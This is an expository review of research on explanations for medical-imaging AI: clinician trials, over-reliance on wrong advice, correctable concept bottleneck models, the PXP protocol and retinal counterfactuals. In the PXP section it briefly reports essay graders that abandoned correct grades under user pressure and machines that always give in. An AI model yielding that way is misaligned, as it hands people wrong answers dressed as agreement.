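| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Advice from a biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and heat maps restored about 2 of those points. The 95% confidence interval for that benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps could have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. These figures don't exactly measure accuracy with wrong advice, because a biased model can be right about some patients by luck.

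In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the fault, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, remember that bones lose density with age, and work out that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour told them that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

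### Explanations in a dermatologist's words

Chanda and colleagues built a program that names the signs it finds in an image and outlines where they are, so that doctors would not have to work out the signs themselves. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles with signs such as "grey patterns" or "thick reticular or branched lines". The program learned to detect these signs, and it diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Because the named signs determine the diagnosis, this explanation is more faithful than a heat map alone, although the program could still detect "grey patterns" by some shortcut.

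In the trial, 116 clinicians first diagnosed images on their own, then with the program's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis. It was 73.2% when they also had the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program scored 81% on its test images.

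When the program was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. There were only two possible diagnoses, so their accuracy in these cases fell from 37.0% to 32.1%, though this drop may also be due to chance. Chanda and colleagues don't give a separate figure for correct advice. If the program was right on about four in five images, the overall rates of agreement suggest that clinicians followed its correct advice roughly 80% of the time without explanations and 82% with them.

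The paper reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust in the program's decisions by 17.5% and confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. These percentages probably exaggerate the change, because they seem to be averages of the percentage changes for each image. In such an average, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%. The average ratings rose by about 3.5%, from 6.72 to 6.95 for trust and from 7.52 to 7.78 for confidence.

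Clinicians trusted the program more when they agreed with it, giving an average rating of 7.55, compared with 4.80 when they disagreed. When the program also showed how certain it was, they still trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones. If a hospital asked its doctors whether the explanations were helpful, they would probably say yes, but the hospital would learn little about whether the doctors caught more mistakes.

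### Newer trials

A second trial had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed the same 16 images twice, first with the program's diagnosis alone and later with an explanation too. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain, but equivalent to less than half an image per dermatologist. This version of the program was more accurate and displayed only the explanation it was most confident about, which may have made the explanations easier to use. But the explanations always came in the second round, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

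It also matters where the gain came from. Among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, or about 9 more correct answers out of 400. They agreed with the program on 342 images without explanations and on 355 with them. In a choice between two diagnoses, these figures imply that they accepted about 11 more correct diagnoses and about 2 more wrong ones. The numbers are small and the gain in this group was not significant. Still, it looks more like closer agreement with a good program than better detection of its mistakes. (Perhaps the explanations helped them recognise real signs of melanoma, which would be a benefit of its own.)

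A study of brain scans gave a similar result to the first melanoma trial. In the study, described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the machine's prediction. Adding heat maps raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of an image, each with a little noise added. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence for any kind of explanation is limited.

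The kind of explanation may matter less than the advice itself. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave each of 121 participants one of three kinds of supporting information: how well the model performs, how much each feature contributed, or similar examples. Participants in each group detected an average of 60% to 62% of strep infections, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule instead of the AI.

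### How far doctors follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong over-reliance can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly made by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

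| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how many of these cases they would have misjudged on their own. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, an unusually high error rate for a product that doctors would use, and ten correct suggestions in a row may have made the radiologists less careful.

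In another experiment with fictitious AI, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from photographs of the eardrum. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians. Perhaps the difference is due to how hard the wrong suggestions were to spot. Both experiments suggest that a doctor needs enough skill to reject the machine's answer without its help, and a heat map does not provide that skill.

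### Why the team can do worse than the machine

Suppose a machine is right in a share a of cases. Let r be the share of those cases that the doctor also gets right after seeing its advice, and w the share that she gets right when the machine is wrong. Their final accuracy is

T = a·r + (1 − a)·w

As the opening section explained, she beats the machine only if she corrects more answers, (1 − a)·w, than she spoils, a·(1 − r). As the machine gets more accurate, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

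The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment kept 82.3% of the machine's correct answers (r = 0.823) and corrected 45.5% of its errors (w = 0.455). At the same rates, with a machine that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 79% of the time (0.9 × 0.823 + 0.1 × 0.455). The least experienced would be right 74% of the time. To beat that machine without correcting more of its errors, the most experienced would have to keep about 95% of its correct answers. Radiologists might well defer more to a machine that seldom failed, but then they would probably catch fewer of its errors.

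A heat map that makes the doctor more willing to accept advice raises r and lowers w. This can improve her accuracy if the machine is good, but only up to the machine's own level. She can exceed that level only if the heat map makes her more sceptical of wrong advice than of right advice. So far, no trial with heat maps has shown a clear effect of this kind.

Doctors who do worse than the machine can still benefit from it. *Enhancing physicians' radiology diagnostics of COVID-19's effects on lung health* found that an algorithm had 39.5% less error than physicians when assessing lung images. With its help, the physicians reduced their error by almost 30%, but still had more error than the algorithm alone. The prostate and knee studies in the opening section followed the same pattern.

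In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from many fields on people working with AI. The teams usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference on average. Most of these experiments were not about medical images, however, and explanations may still help with particular tasks.

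### When checking is cheaper than starting again

An explanation should help if it makes checking an answer easier than working it out. A chess player can check a refutation on the board in seconds, even if she could never have found it. Similarly, a mark on a suspected fracture shows a doctor where to look, and she may see at once whether the bone is broken. The mark would be useful even if it didn't reflect how the network reached its answer, because she can check the bone herself.

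*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* gives an example from genetics, in which a program correctly identified Noonan syndrome in a photograph of a face. Its heat map emphasised the eyes, and users who saw the map improved more than those who saw only the prediction. An expert explained that the map drew attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. Such a cue works for someone who already knows the sign, and one striking case isn't evidence of how often heat maps help.

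A heat map saves the doctor much less time when the machine reports that nothing is wrong. No mark can show that a fracture is absent, so she has to search the whole image as before. For a condition with no clear edge or single location, she may need as long to judge the marked area as to read the whole image. If the machine relies on something doctors can't see, as some programs for eye photographs do, she can't check its answer by looking at the marked area.

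*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations designed to help people check a machine's advice. Fifty-six medical students and doctors looked for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in 24 chest X-rays. The machine's advice was right for 18 and wrong for 6. Half of the participants could open an "evidence card", which had no heat map but told them where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung.

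When the advice was wrong, people with access to the cards moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per image, compared with 6.0 times for the others. They also looked at the X-ray longer, for 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. They accepted wrong advice without any recorded check, such as zooming in or opening a card, in 31.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for the others.

People with the cards rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time, against 51.2% without them. With 28 people in each group and six wrong suggestions each, that is about 95 rejections out of 168 instead of 86. Han and colleagues rightly don't count this as evidence of better diagnosis, and tossing a coin would have rejected half of the wrong suggestions. The cards encouraged people to check more, but people spent longer on the X-ray, so the experiment doesn't show that checking became less work.

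A model that handles both images and text could write such a card for each patient, but its claims would need checking too. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) warn that these models can describe an image convincingly while missing the detail that decides the answer. A doctor can at least check a claim about a visible sign against the image and reject it if it is false. A trial could test whether the cards save work by giving some doctors the advice with a card, some the advice alone and some neither, and recording how long each group takes to reach a correct diagnosis when the machine is wrong.

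## Image classifiers whose findings a user can correct

In a concept bottleneck model, a doctor can correct a false claim in the machine's explanation and get a new diagnosis. The model first scores a list of findings that doctors have names for, such as a bone spur. It then works out the diagnosis from those scores alone, so changing a score can change the diagnosis. With other models, the doctor can usually only ignore the false claim, and the diagnosis stays the same.

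Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a model of this kind. It has two parts:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here x is the image, c is the list of scores and y is the verdict. g scores each finding in the image, and f computes the verdict from those scores alone. To train the model, developers need images on which people have labelled both the findings and the verdict. The trained model can score new images without labels.

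### Removing a bone spur

Suppose a model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from three findings. It scores each finding from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A total of 2.5 or more means severe arthritis.

| Finding | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow joint space | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
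| Bone spur | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Hardened bone | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 2.75 (severe) | 1.40 (not severe) |

The doctor sees that the supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image. She sets its score to 0, the total falls to 1.40, and the model no longer reports severe arthritis. She can also restore the spur's score and check what would happen if the joint space were normal. The total would then be 1.55, again too low for a severe verdict, so the original verdict depended on both findings.

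A heat map shows only where the program found something, but these scores are the actual input to the verdict. Why g gave the spur 0.9 is still as opaque as in any other network. The weights also describe the model rather than the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which often accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can therefore make the grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the knee.

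### The first results

Koh and colleagues tested classifiers in which one part, g, scores the findings in an image and another, f, classifies the image from those scores. They used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten findings and four grades of severity, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 features such as wing colour. They trained the models in three ways. In separate training, f learns from people's labels for the findings. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both parts learn at once, and g's scores can be adjusted to make f's classifications more accurate.

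| Model | Typical error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Separate training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where radiologists already use findings like these to assign the grade, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. It also reduced errors on unfamiliar backgrounds. When Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background in training and then shuffled the backgrounds, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the jointly trained bottleneck model 48.2%. Many species share a feature such as a striped breast, so g is trained on that feature against many backgrounds and is less likely to confuse it with the background.

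To measure the value of corrections, Koh and colleagues had a program replace the model's scores with the labelled values. Correcting two findings per X-ray lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of features. No people took part, and the program never made a mistake, so these figures show roughly what a perfect user could achieve.

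Even correct information can change a classifier's right answer to a wrong one. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that systematic corrections raised accuracy on bird photographs from 76.5% to 83.2%. The corrections fixed 60.7% of the model's errors but made 9.9% of its right answers wrong. On the roughly 5,800 test photographs, that is about 830 answers fixed and 440 made wrong. At those rates, correcting every image helps only if the model is wrong on more than about 14% of them. With a more accurate model, it would be better to correct only the doubtful cases.

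### Which finding to check first

A doctor with little time can't check every finding on every image. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore compares models under a fixed limit on the number of corrections, and notes that the value of those corrections depends on which findings and images people are asked to check. Koh and colleagues checked the findings in the same order on every X-ray, but the best finding to check can vary from patient to patient.

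In the knee example, suppose each score is an accurate probability that the finding is present, and the doctor has time to check only one finding.

| Finding | Chance that it is absent | Verdict if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow joint space | 40% | Not severe (1.55) |
| Bone spur | 10% | Not severe (1.40) |
| Hardened bone | 80% | Severe (2.55) |

If any of the three findings is definitely present, the total rises and the verdict stays severe. Checking the hardened bone is pointless because the verdict would stay severe even if it were absent. The joint space is the best one to check, since doing so has a 40% chance of changing the verdict, compared with 10% for the spur.

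But in this patient, the model's mistake was the spur. If the doctor checks the joint space and confirms that it is narrow, the total rises to 3.55. Without the false spur it would be 2.20, which is not severe. Her correct answer has moved the model further from the right result. A program that asks only about its uncertain findings will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence, so the doctor also needs to be able to correct a finding it didn't ask about.

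The best finding to check also depends on who is available. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) studies a program that chooses which findings to ask a person about, and sorts 13 findings on chest X-rays by the expertise they require. Anyone can see a fracture or a medical device, a nurse or physician can recognise an enlarged heart, and some findings need a radiologist. A clinic could have a nurse answer the easy questions and ask the radiologist only those that are difficult and likely to change the program's classification.

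### What people do with the controls

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested such models with 705 people recruited online. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other told apart two species of sparrow. Each person saw ten items, of which the model got eight right. The model based each verdict on six findings, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. The figures show how often people gave the right answer.

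| What people received | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's verdict | 81% | 79% |
| The verdict and the findings | 83% | 82% |
| The verdict and findings they could correct | 83% | 83% |

People who could correct the findings did slightly better than the model's 80% in both tasks, which is unusual for a human-machine team. But being able to correct the findings helped only a little more than seeing them. None of the differences between the three groups with help was statistically significant.

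About a third of the people who could correct findings never did. When classifying birds, those who used the controls were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the verdict. They may simply have been more attentive, though Bogani and colleagues point out that leaving out the inactive people made no difference when classifying emails. People also agree more easily on a sparrow's features than on whether an email creates time pressure, so corrections to the bird findings are more likely to be right.

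The rates of correction support this. With the birds, people changed 33% of the wrong findings and 5% of the right ones. With the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones. At these rates, people fix more findings than they spoil only if more than 13% of the findings are wrong on the birds, or 29% on the emails. (Some of the changes may have been experiments rather than corrections.)

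The controls did not fully protect people from the model's mistakes. When the model misidentified a bird, people who could correct its findings were right 60% of the time. Judging from the published averages, people without help were right on roughly 69% of the same images. This loss was offset by the birds the model identified correctly, where its advice raised people's accuracy from 74% to 89%.

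In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to distinguish melanoma from a harmless growth in ten images. Their model scored 22 clinical findings, and the doctors could adjust each score with a slider. Seven doctors made 93 adjustments, about half of which seemed to be exploration rather than error correction. Only 14 of the adjustments changed the model's classification. The doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the others.

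The doctors' adjustments often made the findings more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighs the findings differently than the doctors do. A dermatologist may correct the sign she considers decisive and learn that the model gives it little weight, but the diagnosis is no better. With only 12 doctors, the study can't rule out a useful benefit.

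Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards. Of the 52 who could correct its reading, 23 did. Their corrections tended to improve its suggestions only when Furby and colleagues had deliberately made the model less accurate. With the accurate model, corrections made the suggestions worse, perhaps because people were trying out values to see what would happen.

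### Scores that contain more than their names

A score can also contain information about something other than the finding it is named for. Suppose two knees have no bone spur, and g gives one a score of 0.02 and the other 0.08. If g and f were trained together, that small difference may reflect something else that helps predict the grade, such as the patient's age. The doctor reads both scores as "no spur". If she sets the second one to 0, she makes the finding more accurate but removes the other information, and the predicted grade may become less accurate.

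Koh and colleagues saw a sign of this problem on knee X-rays: when joint training put too little emphasis on getting the findings right, replacing the model's scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Some of the accuracy that joint training recovered on the birds may also come from hidden information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) questions whether joint training serves the purpose of such a model at all.

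With separate training, f learns only from findings that people have labelled, so it can't learn to use extra information hidden in g's scores. Bogani and colleagues trained their models this way and used only yes-or-no findings. Separate training can make a model less accurate when nobody corrects it. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that it gave the best results once all ten findings were correct, but slightly worse results before any corrections.

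The list of findings can also be too short. If the knee model has no score for a fracture, a doctor who sees one has nowhere to enter it, and f can't take it into account. Developers could give f the image as well as the scores. But f might then detect the bone spur from the image, and setting the spur's score to 0 would no longer remove its influence. A list also can't include a sign that nobody has named, like some of the ideas researchers found in AlphaZero.

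Replacing the list with ordinary text would give users more freedom. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), one program describes the image in a caption, and a second classifies the image from the caption alone. A user could add to the caption anything she can put into words. To test this, the experimenters added one typical feature of the correct class to each caption in the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. On flower photographs, accuracy on these classes rose from 60.6% to 72.8%.

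However, the experimenters had to know the right answer to choose the feature. A user who already knew the flower wouldn't need the program. Without that knowledge, she might add a feature of the wrong flower, and the figures don't show how easily that would mislead the classifier.

Some systems let users edit the machine's reasoning as well as its description of the input. In *Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 180 musicians use three versions of a composing tool based on the language model GPT-4o, for two weeks each and in varying order. One version hid the model's reasoning, another displayed it, and the third let the musicians edit it. Hu and colleagues report that the third version especially helped beginners notice and dispute how the tool had interpreted their requests.

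The first two versions differed only in whether they displayed the reasoning, so comparing them is a fair test of displaying it. The study can't isolate the effect of editing, because the editable version also warned musicians when the music drifted towards conventional patterns and offered them alternatives, which could explain some or all of the benefit. A piece of music has no correct answer, so the study also can't show whether editable reasoning helps people fix a machine's mistakes. For a diagnostic tool, someone would also have to show that the displayed text determines the output, which f guarantees in a concept bottleneck model.

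### Making a correction last

Removing the false bone spur corrects only that patient's result, so the next patient with the same flaw in the image will get the same false spur. *Posthoc Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes editing the model itself to make a correction last. For example, if a skin cancer model had a score for "ruler in the image", its developers could set the weight of that score to zero.

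Users can help choose such edits. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people picked concepts to remove from a model that had to work with a new kind of image. Removing the concepts they picked improved the model more than removing random ones did, and only slightly less than further training did.

When the fault lies in g, removing a weight isn't enough, and the model has to learn to process the image differently. In explanatory interactive learning, the user can mark an explanation as wrong even if the verdict is right. This could help correct the classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A user would mark the snow as a bad reason, and the developers would copy the wolf photographs with grass or sand in place of the snow, label the copies "wolf", and retrain the model. Because snow would no longer predict the answer in the training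 images, the model would have to rely on something else. The developers should then test it on many other photographs, because retraining a network to fix one fault can change its verdicts elsewhere.

The best evidence that users' corrections can last comes from PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s that interpreted laboratory results with a set of rules. It did not use images or a neural network. As Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, PEIRS displayed its conclusion for each report and the rules that had led to it. If the pathologist disagreed with either, he entered a correction, and the program added or changed a rule so that its conclusion matched the correction.

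PEIRS started with about 200 rules. A pathologist who had never programmed added roughly six a day, bringing the total to 950 after about 120 working days. The system interpreted around 500 reports a day and gave the right conclusion for the right reasons in about 92% of cases. Baskar and colleagues don't say how accurate the original 200 rules were, so we can't tell from these figures how much the corrections improved the system. A commercial successor had about 3,000 rules by 2013 and remained in use until October 2022, when it was interpreting about 8,000 reports a day.

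Rules are easier to correct than a neural network because the pathologist can see which rule failed and can restrict the exception to similar cases. But PEIRS always accepted his correction, so if he was wrong, the mistake became a rule and affected later patients too.

### A protocol in which both sides can object

A machine that can object to a correction might prevent some of those mistakes. In the position paper that retold the story of Thompson's chess table, Srinivasan and colleagues argue that a machine should be able to use what people tell it as well as explain itself. They give the example of a program that must separate two kinds of points on a blank background. It can only guess until a geographer supplies a map, which shows that all the points of one kind are port cities. If the program then becomes more accurate, it must have been able to use the map.

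Baskar and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol called PXP, in which a person and a machine take turns to send a prediction and an explanation. Each message also has a tag. INIT opens a session and TERM closes it. For the four tags in between, the recipient compares the message with its own prediction and explanation:

| Prediction | Explanation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | RATIFY |
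| Agrees | Disagrees | REVISE if the recipient can change its own view to fit, otherwise REFUTE |
| Disagrees | Agrees | REVISE if the recipient can change its own view to fit, otherwise REFUTE |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | REJECT |

Suppose a machine opens a session about another knee with the verdict "severe arthritis", based on a narrow joint space and a bone spur. The doctor agrees that the arthritis is severe but sees hardened bone instead of a spur, so she sends REFUTE with her own verdict and reasons. The machine finds that it can adopt her explanation without becoming less accurate, and it replies with REVISE, citing the narrow joint space and the hardened bone. The doctor sends RATIFY and closes the session. If her explanation had conflicted with what the machine had learned from other X-rays, it could have sent REFUTE instead, and she might have looked at the image again.

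Baskar and colleagues use the tags to define when a session is intelligible. It is intelligible to the doctor if she sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and no REJECT. The same rule applies to the machine, and if both meet it, the session is two-way intelligible. REFUTE alone doesn't count, because the tag doesn't show whether she understood the explanation and found a mistake or couldn't follow it. The definition is easy to apply but rather crude, since a doctor who explains exactly what is wrong with a diagnosis has clearly understood it.

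A machine that always gives in to the user also fully satisfies the definition. If the doctor wrongly disputes the explanation, the machine sends REVISE and she sends RATIFY, so the session counts as two-way intelligible even though its result is wrong. Many of the essay graders that changed correct grades under pressure would score well on this measure. The protocol assumes that a machine revises only when this improves its performance, so any program that uses the protocol needs a way to check whether a revision is an improvement.

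### The trials so far

Baskar and colleagues first applied the tags to an older study in which a radiologist had assessed a program's diagnoses of Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The program had the structure of a concept bottleneck model. Neural networks scored findings such as cloudy areas in the lungs, and a decision tree used the scores to make a diagnosis. The program was about as accurate as a network without named findings.

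In one case, the program ruled out Covid-19 partly because it rated cloudy areas as unlikely. The radiologist replied that it had missed a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with the disease. A program that could revise its findings might have re-examined that area, but this one could not respond.

The radiologist's comments on 30 X-rays amounted to 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and 2 rejections. The radiologist judged 21 of the verdicts correct, but found the explanations for 4 of them incomplete or wrong. A doctor who saw only the verdicts would have missed these faults, which might lead to a wrong verdict on another patient. Nobody used the protocol at the time, so the exercise shows that the tags can describe such an exchange, but not that they improve it.

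In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) ran the protocol with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which diagnosed 20 X-rays and explained its answers. No radiologists were available, so the researchers used a database of expert diagnoses and reports in place of the human participant. Another language model judged whether two explanations agreed. Each session could run to ten messages, and neither side could send REJECT early in a session.

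In a typical run, 19 of the 20 sessions were two-way intelligible. The database, which stood in for the expert, ratified the model's first answer in 4 sessions, so most agreements came only after an objection. But the database was always right and could never revise its answers, so the two could agree only if the model's answer matched the database's. The trial shows that a language model can use a correct objection, but not what would happen if a radiologist sent a wrong one.

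Two chemists then used the protocol themselves to discuss with the model how to make 20 drug molecules. Nineteen of one chemist's sessions and 17 of the other's were two-way intelligible. For these sessions, Mestha and colleagues left out a check used in the X-ray trial, where the model revised an answer only if the change improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. The model still accepted the chemists' corrections, but its performance did not reliably improve.

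## Recognising in an eye photograph what doctors cannot see

A doctor can correct a machine's finding only if she can judge it herself, and in some tasks she can't. Some models can tell whether a patient is male or female from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors routinely examine these photographs but didn't know that they showed the patient's sex. The skill has little medical use, but it is a good test case because the machine's answer can be checked against the patient's record.

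In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported the first model that could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.97, so it would pick out the man in 97% of random pairs of one man and one woman. The result interested many ophthalmologists, but Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated it.

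Other teams soon built models that could do the same, though usually less well. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their model correctly classified 86.5% of photographs from the collection it had learned from, but only 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere. The drop is probably real, because it is larger than the margin of error of about 5 percentage points that comes from testing just 252 outside photographs. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, studied a mixed group of clinic patients and reached 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans.

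Models can also infer a patient's recorded race from X-rays, as Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues trained a similar model on chest X-rays from Boston. It distinguished patients recorded as Black from the others with an area under the curve of 0.961. Race is a social category, so an answer counts as correct if it matches the hospital's record. A model built to diagnose disease might pick up the same information without its users noticing.

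### Changing the picture to see what matters

Heat maps show where a model found something but not what it found, so researchers also generate counterfactual images. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) defines these as images with a small, realistic change that alters the classifier's verdict. Lang and colleagues produce them in four steps:

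1. They train a classifier and test it on images it has not seen.
2. They train a generator, a second network that redraws images from lists of numbers. The copies must look like the originals and get nearly the same output from the classifier. This forces the generator to keep details that the classifier uses, even if people overlook them.
3. A program raises or lowers one number at a time, redraws the image and runs the classifier again. It selects the numbers that most often shift the classifier's probability by more than 15 percentage points.
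4. A panel compares images that differ in only one of these numbers. A medical specialist describes the change, and the whole panel, which includes social scientists, suggests why it might matter to the classifier.

Lang and colleagues applied this to eight classifiers. Some of the changes they found were familiar to doctors, which suggests that the method works.

| Change in the picture | What the classifier rates as more likely | The panel's interpretation |
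|---|---|---|
| Cloudy spokes appear in the lens | Cataract | A known sign |
| Veins in the retina widen | The patient smokes | A known association |
| Blood vessels behind the retina become more visible | The patient is male | The opposite of what earlier research suggested |
| Eyeliner gets thicker | Low haemoglobin | Probably a confounder |
| Bones stand out more on a chest X-ray | The record lists the patient as Black | Perhaps denser bones, for unknown reasons |

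A confounder is a feature that tends to appear with a condition in the training images without being a sign of it. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. Thicker eyeliner also raised the estimated probability that the patient was female. The classifier may therefore overestimate a healthy woman's risk because of her make-up.

The panel had no firm explanation for the sign of male sex, but suggested that the men and women in this collection might differ in short-sightedness or eye pigment. In other cases, animations made a change clearly visible, but the experts couldn't describe it or say what it meant. Lang and colleagues did not test the panel's suggestions on new images, so these remain hypotheses.

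Newer generators use diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, while the classifier guides the process towards a chosen classification. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) use these models for retinal images. In *PRISM*, Havaei describes a program that shows what a patient's X-ray would look like without a particular disease. More realistic images should make the changes easier to study, but someone still has to work out what the changes mean.

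### Testing the guesses on other eyes

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) did test their hypotheses. They first trained a small model on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its area under the curve was 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another, far below Poplin's 0.97. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

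Delavari and colleagues then looked at heat maps and at photographs altered to push the model's prediction towards male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The heat maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the scrambling test described earlier. This failure matters less here than it would in a clinic, because the researchers used the pictures only as a source of ideas.

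They wrote down 14 measurable differences from these pictures, such as "men have more branches in their retinal vessels". Nine of the 14 appeared in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine appeared again in another 400 photographs. The last two columns give the effect size, which is the difference between the averages for men and women divided by the standard deviation.

| Measurement | Men (400 photographs) | Women (400 photographs) | Effect in first 100 | Effect in next 400 |
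|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points where vessels meet or end | 349 | 333 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Vessel branches | 351 | 335 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Total vessel length, in pixels | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Vessel cover in the upper outer quarter | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The effects shrank a lot in the second test, as often happens when researchers use a small sample to choose which results to pursue. Without the second test, Delavari and colleagues would have reported four differences that did not hold up and greatly overestimated most of the others. The last two in the table only just reached significance. Even those results may be less certain than they look, because the 500 photographs came from only 367 patients and the statistical test treated every photograph as independent.

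The differences are also too small for a doctor to have noticed by chance. If the measurements follow a bell curve, choosing the eye with more meeting points would identify the man in only about 58% of pairs of one man and one woman.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach people these signs. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and picked the man's. The training lasted about 15 minutes and included an illustrated presentation on the signs and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Everyone then judged 100 pairs without feedback.

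| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups were guessing before training. Afterwards they did clearly better than chance, and the ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. These later scores were lower than those during practice, perhaps because the practice pairs were clearer or because the feedback had helped.

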